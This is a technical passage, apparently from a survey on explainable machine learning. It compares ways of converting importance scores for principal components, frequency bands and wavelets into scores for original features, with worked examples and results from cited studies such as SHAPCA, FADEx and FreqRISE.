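Let s_m be the score of component m. For the input (1.5, 0.5, 1), occluding the components gives s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 1. Four rules divide these scores as follows:

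| Rule | Part of s_m given to feature j | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed loadings | w_jm · s_m | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 3.83 |
| Absolute loadings | \|w_jm\| · s_m | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 3.83 |
| Squared loadings | w_jm² · s_m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Signed shares | s_m · w_jm(x_j − μ_j)/z_m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Occluding the features directly | – | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Signed loadings are the least suitable for converting scores. If the software returns z1 with the opposite sign, its loadings change sign but its score does not, so x1 and x2 get −1.41 instead of 1.41. Absolute loadings avoid this, but the feature scores still don't add up to the total of the component scores. Dividing the absolute loadings by their sum within each component fixes the total and gives feature scores of 1, 1 and 1 here. Squared loadings don't need this correction because the squares in each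 component already add up to 1.

Only the signed shares use the input's feature values. Component m is the sum of the terms w_jm(x_j − μ_j), so each feature's share is its own term divided by the whole sum, and the shares always add up to 1. For a linear model with coefficient b_m on component m, the score is s_m = b_m·z_m. Feature j then receives

b_m · z_m · w_jm(x_j − μ_j)/z_m = b_m · w_jm(x_j − μ_j).

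Summing this over the components gives the pipeline's slope on feature j times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the occlusion score.

For other models, the signed shares preserve the total but may divide it badly, especially when z_m is close to 0. Suppose g is a decision tree that predicts 1 if z1 is above 0 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, −0.9, 0), z1 is 0.07, so the tree predicts 1, and occluding z1 lowers the prediction to 0. The signed shares split this score of 1 into 10 for x1 and −9 for x2, although the prediction can never change by more than 1. Occluding the features directly gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

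The rule can also make scores far too small. If g(z) = z1³, the same input gets scores of 0.004 and −0.003, while direct occlusion gives 0.26 and −0.35. The terms of x1 and x2 nearly cancel, so z1 is close to 0 and has almost no score to divide. Values near 0 are common because components are centred there. If the 150 components of the eigenface classifier were normally distributed, about 12 of them would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of 0 for a typical face.

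### What these rules do in practice

Bardos, Mollas and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction*, used signed loadings on a public diabetes dataset. They reduced ten features to eight components and trained a ridge regression, a linear model with shrunken coefficients. To explain one prediction, they multiplied each coefficient by the component's value and then multiplied these contributions by the loadings. By this method, the fourth feature was the most important, with a negative score. To check this, they set the feature to its mean. As they expected, the prediction rose, from 140.0 to 146.9.

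The check confirms the sign of one score but not its size or rank. With the loadings and coefficients Bardos and colleagues list, the rule gives the fourth feature a score of about −62, nine times the change they observed. It gives the tenth −36, although the pipeline's slope on that feature is close to 0. It gives the fifth +10, but setting that feature to its mean would raise the prediction by about 15, so its score should be about −15. Because the model is linear, signed shares would have given the right scores for all ten features.

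CaTabRa divides scores in proportion to the size of the coefficients and ignores the input's feature values. Its documentation warns that after SHAP scores pass through PCA, they may no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *The hidden dangers of using XAI carelessly* (Netherlands eScience Center, 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) makes the same point and concludes that the converted values lose their original meaning.

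A correct total is weak evidence that the scores are divided correctly among the features, although a wrong total does show an error. In the running example, squared loadings give scores of 1, 1 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 3, but x1 should get three times as much as x2. Rough scores may still be good enough for choosing which features to keep, which is less demanding than explaining one prediction. The nanomaterials study reports no significant loss of information in feature selection beyond a threshold.

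### Dividing permutation importance

Permutation importance describes a whole dataset, so there is no single input from which to compute signed shares. Squared loadings are the natural substitute because they are the average shares of a component's variance. The covariance of x_j with z_m is λ_m·w_jm, where λ_m is the component's variance, so the feature's term accounts for

w_jm · Cov(x_j, z_m)/λ_m = w_jm²

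of that variance. In the running example, squared loadings turn the component scores of 7.2 and 2.0 into 3.6, 3.6 and 2.0 for the three features, compared with 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0 from shuffling the features directly. The ranking changes: x3 is second under direct shuffling but last after the conversion.

Part of the difference comes from the correlation between x1 and x2, which adds to their joint score of 7.2 but not to their separate scores. An analyst could divide the 7.2 as Shapley values do, by averaging what each feature adds when shuffled first and when shuffled second. This gives 4.0 for x1 and 3.2 for x2, compared with 2.0 for x3. Squared loadings give fairly similar scores and also put x3 last, but they don't show the difference between x1 and x2, which comes from the pipeline's errors along the discarded component.

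A more serious problem is that the converted scores depend on how PCA happens to rotate the components. With a correlation of 0.25 between x1 and x2, a typical rotation of 8° has these effects:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loadings, rotated 8° one way | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Squared loadings, rotated 8° the other way | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Shuffling the features directly | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

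The direct scores are the same for both rotations.

### Relative weights and general dominance

Statisticians have used similar conversions in linear regression for decades to divide R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains, among correlated features. General dominance does this with Shapley values. It fits a regression on every subset of the features and averages how much adding each feature raises R². According to *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026), Lindeman and colleagues implicitly proposed this division in 1980. With p features, it requires 2^p − 1 regressions, or more than a billion for 30 features.

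*Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) shows that three faster methods share the same two steps. They first replace the features with uncorrelated variables, whose squared correlations with the target add up to R². They then divide each variable's squared correlation among the features.

All three methods use a set of uncorrelated variables that R. M. Johnson introduced in 1966. Each variable is paired with one feature, and the whole set is as close as possible to the original features. Johnson gave each feature the importance of its paired variable. But when features are highly correlated, a variable can differ a good deal from its paired feature. In 1978, Green, Carroll and DeSarbo therefore divided each variable's importance among the features in proportion to the squared coefficients from regressing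 the variable on them. J. W. Johnson objected in 2000 that correlations among the features also affect these coefficients, and used the squared correlations between variables and features instead. This method, called relative weights, came closer to general dominance than the 1978 method in 28 of 31 datasets.

The running example shows why the choice of uncorrelated variables matters. Take the target 2x1 + x3 and all three features, so that R² is 1. Call the partners of x1 and x2 u1 and u2. Their squared correlations with the target are 0.64 and 0.16. The squared correlation of u1 is 0.8 with x1 and 0.2 with x2, and for u2 these are reversed. Feature x1 therefore receives

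0.8 · 0.64 + 0.2 · 0.16 = 0.544.

The results for all three features are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dominance | 0.544 | 0.256 | 0.2 |
| Relative weights | 0.544 | 0.256 | 0.2 |
| Principal components and squared loadings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last row uses all three components, including the one that the pipeline discards. Their squared correlations with the target are 0.72, 0.2 and 0.08. The 0.72 belongs to the sum of x1 and x2 and the 0.08 to their difference, and squared loadings divide each value equally between x1 and x2. If the target were 2x2 + x3, x1 and x2 would swap roles, but only the sign of the correlation with the difference would change, and squaring removes the sign. A rule that starts from the squared correlations therefore gives the same answer for both targets. With Johnson's variables, the squared correlations of u1 and u2 would swap too, so the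 two targets could still be told apart.

### How well the conversions match general dominance

Chang and Chen tested the conversions on simulated data with 3 to 10 features. For each number of features, they drew 1,000 or 2,500 sets of eigenvalues uniformly from all those a correlation matrix can have. They built ten correlation matrices from each set and drew 100 targets for each matrix, with every direction in feature space equally likely. This gave at least a million cases for each number of features. An influential earlier simulation covered a narrower range of correlations and targets, and some of its correlation matrices were mathematically impossible.

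They measured agreement with general dominance in two ways. Kendall's tau compares rankings and is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The root mean squared error compares the scores themselves. The ranges below cover the averages for 3 to 10 features:

| Uncorrelated variables | How their importance is divided | Kendall's tau | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Squared correlations | −0.05 to 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
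| Principal components | General dominance | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Gram–Schmidt | Squared correlations | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Varimax | Squared correlations | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Johnson's variables | Squared correlations | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Gram–Schmidt takes the features in order and removes from each the part that earlier ones predict. Varimax rotates the variables until each is strongly correlated with a few features and weakly with the rest.

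For principal components, splitting a component's score among features in proportion to their squared correlations with it gives the same shares as using squared loadings. The squared correlation of a standardized feature with component m is λ_m·w_jm², and the factor λ_m cancels when the analyst rescales the shares to sum to 1. The 1978 rule also reduces to squared loadings, which is why Chang and Chen found identical results for the two rules with principal components.

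A tau near 0 means that the converted ranking was, on average, no better than a random one. Chang and Chen kept all the components, so discarded variance cannot be the cause. Dividing the scores better helps only a little. For the second row of the table, they applied general dominance to each component to measure how much each feature contributes to it, which they consider the ideal division, but the rankings still agreed poorly. They suggest that principal components do badly because each one tends to involve many features, whereas Johnson's variables and Varimax components are each tied more closely to a few.

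### Biases in the better methods

Relative weights can also fail when one principal component dominates. The features are then all highly correlated, but Johnson's variables must stay uncorrelated, so each variable is about equally related to every feature and the scores move towards their average. Chang and Chen call this the levelling problem. In their simulations, relative weights became less accurate than the 1978 method when the largest eigenvalue exceeded about 1.5 times the square root of the number of features, provided that no feature was too predictable from the others.

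In a study of job performance with 324 cases and seven predictors, general dominance gave the strongest predictor 21.3% of R², compared with 19.1% for relative weights and 22.5% for the 1978 method. Kendall's tau was 0.81 for relative weights and 0.90 for the 1978 method.

The 1978 method has a different bias: it favours features that the others predict well, whatever the target. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, trace this to the table of shares. The shares of each uncorrelated variable must add up to 1 to preserve R², and the shares that each feature receives must add up to 1 to treat the features equally across all possible targets. The 1978 method generally meets only the first condition. Their most successful correction rescales the rows and columns in turn until both conditions hold, and often outperforms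 relative weights when one component dominates.

Squared loadings meet both conditions if the analyst keeps every component, so meeting them does not guarantee an accurate conversion. Discarding components breaks the second condition. Feature j's shares then add up to only h_j, which is 1/2 for x1 and x2 and 1 for x3. The average score of x3, over all targets that the two retained components can express, would therefore be twice that of x1 or x2.

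### Whether relative weights have a justification

Thomas, Zumbo and colleagues argued in 2014 that the reasoning behind relative weights is flawed and that analysts should stop using them, however closely they match general dominance. They objected that the regression of the features on Johnson's variables measures how much of each feature's variance comes from each variable, while the analyst needs to know how much of each variable's importance belongs to each feature.

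Chang and Chen reply that the original reasoning for relative weights can be set aside. They treat the method as one of many approximations to general dominance, and say it can be judged by how close it comes. This is a reasonable defence of a fast approximation, but it means that relative weights have no independent justification. They are useful only where general dominance is the right measure for the analyst's question and the approximation is known to be good.

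General dominance refits a linear regression for every subset of features, so it measures how much information the features carry about the target, which is often not what someone explaining a trained model wants to know. In the running example, it gives x2 a score of 0.256, higher than the score for x3, even though model h does not use x2. The low tau for principal components therefore does not directly measure how badly back-projection explains a fixed pipeline. But the loss of signs that causes the low tau also matters for a fixed pipeline, because its component scores can be identical even when the feature effects differ.

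*Disentangled Feature Importance* extends relative weights to nonlinear relationships. It transforms the features into independent variables, computes the importance of each variable, and divides that importance among the features according to how sensitive each one is to the variable. For normally distributed features and a linear target, it gives the same result as relative weights. Like general dominance, the method describes the relationship between the features and the target rather than a particular trained model, and it is designed to give credit to features that carry the same information.

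### SHAPCA

Back-projection is attractive for spectra because a substance may produce several peaks far apart. The zones that Contreras and colleagues used for LIME group only neighbouring wavelengths, whereas a component can also combine distant ones that vary together. *SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to explain classifiers of biological tissue.

They apply sparse PCA, a version of PCA that sets many loadings to exactly zero, and keep ten components. They train a classifier on these and compute a SHAP score for each component. To explain one spectrum, they separate the positive scores from the negative ones, multiply each score by the absolute loadings and add up the results at every wavelength. To explain a class, they average the component scores over all spectra assigned to it before multiplying. The plot shows the converted scores as opacity and uses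 colour to show whether the components place each part of the spectrum above or below average.

Because the absolute loadings are not rescaled, the converted scores generally do not add up to the SHAP total. They can also have the wrong sign. For the input (1.5, −0.5, 0) in the running example, z1 has a score of 1, and absolute loadings give 0.71 to both x1 and x2. Occlusion gives 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, so the converted score for x2 is positive even though x2 lowers the prediction.

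Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One consists of 484 Raman spectra from the cheeks of 77 patients, from which they used the healthy samples and the potentially malignant lesions. The other has 5,215 spectra of diffusely reflected light from six materials found in orthopaedic surgery, including muscle, cartilage and bone cement. Sparse PCA lowered the average accuracy in every comparison over 100 runs:

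| Classifier | Raman, without PCA | Raman, sparse PCA | Reflected light, without PCA | Reflected light, sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.0% | 72.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Support vector machine | 75.7% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The explanations, however, became more consistent. Zhang and colleagues trained each pipeline five times on different parts of the training data and explained the same test spectra each time. They compared the explanations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. For random forests, the results were:

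| Explanations compared | SHAP on wavelengths | SHAPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Raman, whole classes | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Raman, single spectra | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Reflected light, whole classes | 0.33 to 0.73 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Reflected light, single spectra | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Support vector machines gave less consistent explanations with either method. For single Raman spectra, the similarity was −0.07 for ordinary SHAP and 0.24 for SHAPCA.

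### Consistency and faithfulness

Consistent explanations are useful to clinicians, who would have little reason to trust a method that highlights different wavelengths after every retraining. But consistency does not show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model does. A method that always highlighted the same peak, whatever the model, would be perfectly consistent. Absolute loadings can behave similarly. They give x1 and x2 equal scores for every input and every model trained on z1 and z2, even when the two features push the prediction in opposite directions.

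Inconsistent explanations can also be correct. Ordinary SHAP was least consistent for bone cement, with a similarity of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues explain that bone cement looks so different from living tissue that many parts of the spectrum can identify it. Five random forests may have learned to use different wavelengths, and if so, faithful explanations of them should differ. Also, SHAPCA was used to explain forests trained on components, while ordinary SHAP was used on forests trained on wavelengths, so some of the improvement may come from more stable models rather than a better way of explaining them.

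Zhang and colleagues also point out that many highlighted regions match known absorption bands. For bone marrow, the regions around 1,200 and 1,700 nm fit its high fat content. This makes the explanations plausible, but PCA would emphasise such bands whatever the classifier, because the spectra vary most there. A direct test of faithfulness would change one band in the original spectrum, run the full pipeline and check whether the prediction changes as the converted score implies. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. A laboratory able to run it on every band would not need the conversion.

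### Replacing loadings when the reduction is nonlinear

Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP place similar inputs close together on a two-dimensional map, but the coordinates are not weighted sums of the features. These methods have no loadings, and a feature can affect the coordinates differently in different parts of the map.

The local equivalent of the loadings is the Jacobian matrix J, which contains the slope of each reduced coordinate with respect to each feature at a given input. A small change h in the features moves the coordinates by approximately J·h. For PCA, J equals Wᵀ at every input. If a model has slopes b on the reduced coordinates, its slopes on the features are Jᵀb, or Wb for PCA.

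Bardos and colleagues' method, LXDR, estimates these slopes by fitting a linear model for each coordinate to nearby inputs. They tested it on PCA, where the correct slopes are known, and recovered the loadings almost exactly. LXDR requires a reduction that can place new inputs, which standard t-SNE cannot do because it computes the positions of all its points together.

*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using only points that are already on the map. It finds each input's nearest neighbours in the original features and records how far each neighbour lies from the input, both in the features and on the map. It then estimates J with a regularized regression that predicts the distances on the map from those in the features and gives closer neighbours more weight. With more than 50 features, it first applies PCA to the neighbourhood, then estimates the Jacobian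 for the components and multiplies it by the loadings. Multiplying by the loadings converts the slopes exactly, as it does for LIME.

FADEx gives each feature one importance score for its effect on the map. It splits J into perpendicular directions in the feature space, each with a singular value λ_i that measures how strongly the map stretches it. If v_ij is the entry for feature j in direction i, the score is

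Σ_i (λ_i/λ_1) · |v_ij · x_j|.

The score has no sign, but the columns of J show which way a point would move if a feature increased. In a UMAP plot of breast tumours, for example, increasing the "area error" feature would move points near the boundary towards the malignant cluster. The score also depends on where zero falls on a feature's scale, since a feature with a value of 0 always gets a score of 0. A temperature of 0 °C would therefore score 0, but the same temperature in kelvin could score higher than all the other features.

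To check the estimated slopes, Meneses and colleagues fitted them to 70% of each input's neighbours and predicted the direction in which the other 30% would lie. On a dataset with 166 features, the predicted and actual directions agreed closely when the neighbourhood was large enough, usually about 10% of the data, and agreed better for smoother maps. The check did not test the predicted distance of movement.

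They also tested whether the highest-scoring features matter. On 64-feature images of handwritten digits, they removed the top 15 features for the digit 0 and redrew the maps. The cluster of zeros largely broke up or mixed with other digits in both the UMAP and the t-SNE maps. This is evidence that the scores are faithful to the map, which consistency between training runs cannot show.

Even an accurate Jacobian can convert only slopes, not occlusion scores. Suppose the reduced coordinate is x² and the model returns it unchanged. At x = 2, the slope is 4, so a linear calculation predicts that setting x to 0 will lower the output by 8, but the output falls by only 4, from 4 to 0. Signed shares fail in the same way, because they would give x 200% of the coordinate's score.

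FADEx explains a map rather than a prediction, and it is most useful when the map cannot place new inputs. A pipeline that makes predictions for new patients or products must be able to reduce new inputs, so an analyst can change a feature, rerun the reduction and measure the effect on the prediction directly.

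## Explaining a model of original features through components or frequencies

Components can also help explain a model trained on the original features. Frequencies can too, for instance when the model's input is the thousands of samples in a sound recording. The analyst uses these variables only for the explanation, without retraining the model.

### Transform, perturb, invert

Singh, Ha and Yu's group set out the general procedure in 2020 under the name TRIM, short for transformation importance. According to Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, it works with any technique that explains single predictions. With occlusion, it has four steps:

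1. Transform the input x into s = T(x), for example into its principal components.
2. Replace part of s by a baseline, which gives s′.
3. Invert the transformation to get a full input, x′ = T⁻¹(s′).
4. Run the unchanged model f on x′ and compare the prediction with f(x).

The explained function is f∘T⁻¹, which applies T⁻¹ and then f. Permutation importance and LIME can treat it as an ordinary model with input s.

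Model h from the running example, h(x) = 2x1 + x3, predicts 4 for the input (1.5, 0.5, 1). With all three components and the mean as baseline, the procedure gives:

| Occluded component | Altered input | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| z2 = x3 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| z3 = (x1 − x2)/√2 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The low-variance component z3 gets a score because h, unlike the pipeline, depends on it. Written in components, h is √2·z1 + z2 + √2·z3. The model uses only two features but all three components, so the change of variables makes it look more complicated.

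### Adding back what the transformation loses

If the analyst keeps only some of the components, T⁻¹ returns the reconstruction instead of the original input. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, correct for this by explaining

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s) + r), where r = x − T⁻¹(T(x)).

The analyst computes the residual r once, from the original input, and leaves it unchanged while perturbing s. With only z1 and z2, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 1) and r is (0.5, −0.5, 0). Model h then makes these predictions:

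| | With r | Without r |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 3 |
| z1 set to its mean | 2 | 1 |
| z2 set to its mean | 3 | 2 |

Without r, comparing the altered predictions with the original 4 gives scores of 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. Even occluding nothing would give a score of 1. Comparing the altered predictions with 3, the prediction for the reconstruction, gives the right scores here, but only because h is linear. Suppose a decision tree predicts 1 if x1 is above 1.2 and 0 otherwise. It predicts 1 for the original input but 0 for the reconstruction, and still 0 after z1 is occluded, so occluding z1 appears to have no effect. With r, occluding z1 lowers x1 from 1.5 to 0.5 and the prediction from 1 to 0.

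The residual can have its own score. Removing it lowers the prediction of h from 4 to 3, which shows how much the two chosen components leave out. A large residual score means the explanation omits something the model uses.

### Forty texture features and a few components

In a case study from the Andes of central Chile, an analyst trained a random forest to recognize rock glaciers, creeping masses of ice-rich permafrost with no ice visible on the surface. The data covered 1,000 locations, half on rock glaciers. Six of the 46 features described the terrain, such as slope angle, and the other 40 measured striped textures in satellite images. A typical texture feature had a correlation of 0.92 with the feature most similar to it. Correlations between texture and terrain features were at most 0.30.

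The analyst therefore applied PCA to the texture features alone. The first two components accounted for 72.2% of the variance in those features. The first component was nearly an average of all 40 features, so it measured how striped the surface was. The second was high where the pattern had no distinct, repeated stripes. PCA on all 46 features would have mixed texture with terrain and made the components harder to name.

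Permutation importance and SHAP both ranked slope angle first. The first two texture components also ranked very high, and later ones contributed much less. The individual texture features all had low permutation scores, because the forest can still use many similar features when one is shuffled. Shuffling the first component changes all 40 together. Both results describe the forest correctly, but only the component scores show that it relies heavily on texture.

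Explaining the forest in this way did not affect its accuracy, which was 80.8% when tested across two separate regions, compared with 78.9% for a forest trained on components. The difference is 19 of the 1,000 locations, which is weak evidence that PCA harms accuracy in general. A stronger reason to explain the existing model is that an analyst often cannot retrain it.

### Keeping one feature intact

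Components can be difficult to name even within a group of related features. Partial orthogonalization avoids this by keeping one feature x_s and removing from every other feature the part that x_s predicts linearly. For standardized features,

w_s = x_s and w_i = x_i − b_i·x_s,

where b_i is the correlation between x_i and x_s. The inverse is x_i = w_i + b_i·w_s. Changing x_s while holding the other variables w_i fixed therefore also changes every feature correlated with x_s.

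In the running example, keeping x2 makes x1 equal to w1 + 0.8·x2. Raising x2 by 1 raises x1 by 0.8 and the prediction of h by 1.6, although h does not use x2. The permutation scores for h show how this differs from the other ways of shuffling:

| Shuffling method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 2.88 | 0 | 2 |
| After partial orthogonalization | 8 | 5.12 | 2 |

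Unlike conditional shuffling, partial orthogonalization changes x2 together with the features that usually vary with it. The score of 5.12 is useful if x2 represents a whole group, as a June measurement of vegetation might represent several neighbouring weeks. It would mislead someone who wants to know whether h uses x2 itself.

The rock glacier study also used this technique to examine a quantity that the forest never received. The topographic wetness index is the logarithm of catchment area divided by the tangent of slope angle. The analyst varied the index and reconstructed slope and catchment area from it. For comparison, the analyst retrained the forest with the index as an extra feature. The table shows how often the index in an altered input differed by more than 5% from the value given by the formula:

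| Explanation method | Index reconstructed into existing features | Index added and forest retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects, which add up the effects of small changes | 1% | 3.5% |
| SHAP | 4% | 12% |
| Partial dependence, which gives all cases the same value and averages the predictions | 6% | 35% |

Reconstruction kept the three quantities more consistent with one another, but it could still produce unrealistic terrain. Partial dependence and permutation importance doubled the range of slope angles, extending it about 20° beyond the data at each end, while accumulated local effects and SHAP widened the ranges by only about 25%.

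### Frequency bands in cosmology

Signals such as sound are often easier to describe by frequency than by individual samples. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, showed this with a small network they built by hand. It had one filter that passed slow waves and another that passed fast ones, and it classified signals by which filter responded. An explanation in time highlighted points throughout each wave without showing why they mattered. An explanation in frequency had a single peak, at 1 Hz for a slow signal and 4 Hz for a fast one.

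The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and its inverse recovers the signal exactly, so the residual is zero. Singh and colleagues used the transform to explain a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from maps of mass, which are inferred from the way gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies. They trained the network on simulated maps, and its estimates explained 92% of the variance in the density on test maps. They wanted to check that the network had not learned to exploit errors in the simulation.

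Singh and colleagues scored each frequency band with contextual decomposition, which splits the activity in every layer of the network into a part due to that band and a remainder. Unlike occlusion, this requires access to the network's internals. The most important bands were at intermediate scales, which they link to galaxy clusters. These clusters are very sensitive to the density of matter. The result is reassuring because the simulations lose detail at finer scales. But a simulation error could also affect intermediate scales, and the scores alone would not reveal it.

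Singh and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They generated random signals, chose one frequency and labelled each signal by whether its value at that frequency was above the median. They trained a network to predict the labels and checked whether each method ranked the chosen frequency first. Over 500 datasets, contextual decomposition failed in 0.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% for SHAP and 4.2% for Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input. The test was fairly easy because only one frequency mattered and the signals' values were independent, whereas frequencies in real recordings often vary together.

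### Masking frequencies

*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) scores frequencies by perturbation alone, so it needs only the model's predictions. It makes thousands of copies of a signal, removes a random half of the frequencies from each, inverts the transform and runs the model. A frequency's score is the average probability of the class among the copies that keep that frequency.

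One test of FreqRISE used sums of sine waves whose class depended on which of four frequencies were present. Two networks, one trained with little noise and the other with much more, classified every test signal correctly. FreqRISE gave the relevant frequencies the highest scores for both networks. Integrated Gradients found 99.1% of them for the first network but only 52.4% for the second. Since the second network also had to detect these frequencies to classify the signals, the lower figure probably reflects a weakness of Integrated Gradients.

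For recordings of spoken digits, the best choice of variables depended on the question. Brüsch and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts step by step and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class fell. Lower values mean that it fell faster:

| Parts scored and removed | Network recognizing the digit | Network recognizing the speaker's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Moments in time | 0.207 | 0.266 |
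| Frequencies | 0.119 | 0.226 |
| Frequencies at particular moments | 0.076 | 0.230 |

A spoken digit is a sequence of sounds, so both frequency and timing matter, whereas gender is related to the pitch of the voice. But the rows are not strictly comparable, since removing 5% of the frequencies changes a recording differently from silencing 5% of its duration.

The same difficulty affects a test by Kechris and colleagues on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. They applied Integrated Gradients to f∘T⁻¹ and deleted the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores. This changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 when they deleted the top 3% of time points. But deleting a frequency alters the whole recording, while deleting time points leaves the rest untouched. Deleting random frequencies is a fairer comparison, and it changed the estimate by only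 9 beats. Deleting the loudest frequencies would be a stricter one, because they may affect a network more than random ones regardless of the explanation. Brüsch and colleagues made this comparison for spoken digits, and FreqRISE did better.

### Artifacts from removing single frequencies

Setting some of a signal's frequencies to zero can add oscillations to the signal. In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) kept only the frequencies between 124 and 130 Hz in a recording of a man saying "one". The abrupt cut-off created oscillations, especially visible in the first third of the recording, that did not appear with a gradual-edged filter. A model given the abruptly filtered recording could therefore be responding to these oscillations.

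FLEXtime uses gradual filters to divide the signal into frequency bands, then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band to find a small set that preserves the prediction. Brüsch and colleagues tested it by keeping only the most important 10% of the frequencies and recording the average probability of the correct class. For spoken digits, this was 0.91, compared with 0.56 for a similar method that weights single frequencies. For sleep stages, it was 0.75 compared with 0.62, but for heart rhythms the single-frequency method scored slightly higher. Learning the weights requires the model's gradients, so FLEXtime is not suitable for a model that the analyst can only query.

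The filtered bands do not always add up exactly to the original signal; the difference is the residual. An analyst measuring the effect of removing one band could add the residual back. But an analyst testing whether a few bands are sufficient would have to remove the residual too, because it might contain information that helps the model.

The sleep example also shows that an explanation is hard to judge by prior knowledge. For one stage of light sleep, FLEXtime highlighted frequencies around 13 Hz, matching the bursts of brain activity that specialists use to identify that stage. For wakefulness, it did not highlight the expected 8–13 Hz waves. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that the electrode was too far forward on the head to record them well. This is plausible, but without a recording from another position, we cannot rule out the network's behaviour or the explanation method as the cause.

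### Wavelets

A frequency in the Fourier transform has no location. Wavelets are short waves, each with a position and a scale, so an explanation based on them can separate an elephant's outline from the texture of its skin in the same part of a picture. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* applies masks to an image's wavelet coefficients and runs the model on the resulting images. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead, which require fewer runs of the model.

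Kasmi and colleagues tested their scores by adding features to an empty input in order of importance, and by deleting them from the full input in the same order. A good explanation should give a high average class probability in the first test and a low one in the second:

| Integrated Gradients applied to | Images, adding | Images, deleting | Sounds, adding | Sounds, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
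| Original inputs | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.267 | 0.047 |
| Wavelets | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.436 | 0.260 |

Wavelets did better in both tests on images. Part of the gain in the first test may come from wavelet compression, since a few coefficients can restore a recognizable picture while scattered pixels cannot. On sounds, the wavelet scores did worse than all four comparison methods in the deletion test.

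### When to trust a transformed space

An analyst cannot tell from a model's predictions which variables to use. Ha and colleagues point out that after any invertible linear change of variables, a model can make the same predictions with different weights. They propose choosing wavelets that give a network's explanation as few nonzero scores as possible. In simulations, this came close to recovering the wavelets that had generated the target. But they chose the method's settings by comparing its output with the correct wavelets, which an analyst with real data could not do.

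A short explanation is useful only if its parts mean something. In recordings of brain activity, one electrode picks up several sources at once, so Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis to separate them. When they kept only the source with the highest score, a network's estimated probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept a random source. This supports the score as a measure of what the network relies on, but a neurologist still has to judge whether that source represents seizure activity. Kechris and colleagues warn that choosing a bad space for the explanation can produce "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading".

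The transformation also has to be reversible after a perturbation, not just for the original input. To examine frequencies at particular moments, FreqRISE uses overlapping windows of 455 samples that start 35 samples apart, so most samples belong to 13 windows. If an analyst masks a frequency in one window, the inversion can restore some of it from the overlapping windows. The analyst can check how much of the intended change remains by transforming the altered signal again.

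Some models prepare their input in a way that cannot be reversed. Many sound classifiers, for example, receive a spectrogram that records the strength of each frequency band but not the phase, which describes how the waves line up. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) therefore perturbs the sound before this step and repeats each model's preparation exactly, which is the same solution as perturbing features before PCA. One of the paper's replacements for a masked part is noise scaled to the recording's average strength at that frequency, which avoids leaving an unnatural silence.

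Finally, the inverted inputs have to be realistic. The rock glacier data included the minimum, median, maximum and range (maximum minus minimum) of each filter's response. Shuffling components preserves exact linear relationships like the one defining the range, but it can break inequalities, so an altered input could have a minimum above its median. The analyst can check for such violations before running the model and count how many altered values fall outside the range of the data.

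## Building models that need less translation between components and features

An analyst who can retrain the model can avoid some of the translation between components and features. Nguyen and colleagues propose moving PCA inside a neural network, a method they call PCsInit (principal components initialization). The network takes the original features as input, so an explanation technique applied to it returns scores for those features.

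### PCsInit step by step

The analyst applies PCA to the training data and, in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps enough components to retain at least 95% of the variance. The retained eigenvectors become the starting weights of the network's first layer, which has one unit per component. This layer has no activation function (the nonlinear step that usually follows a layer's weighted sums), so at first its outputs are exactly the components. Its weights stay frozen for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) while the later layers train, and then the whole network trains for 170 more. The later layers start from random weights, and the delay gives them time to adapt before they can disturb the first layer.

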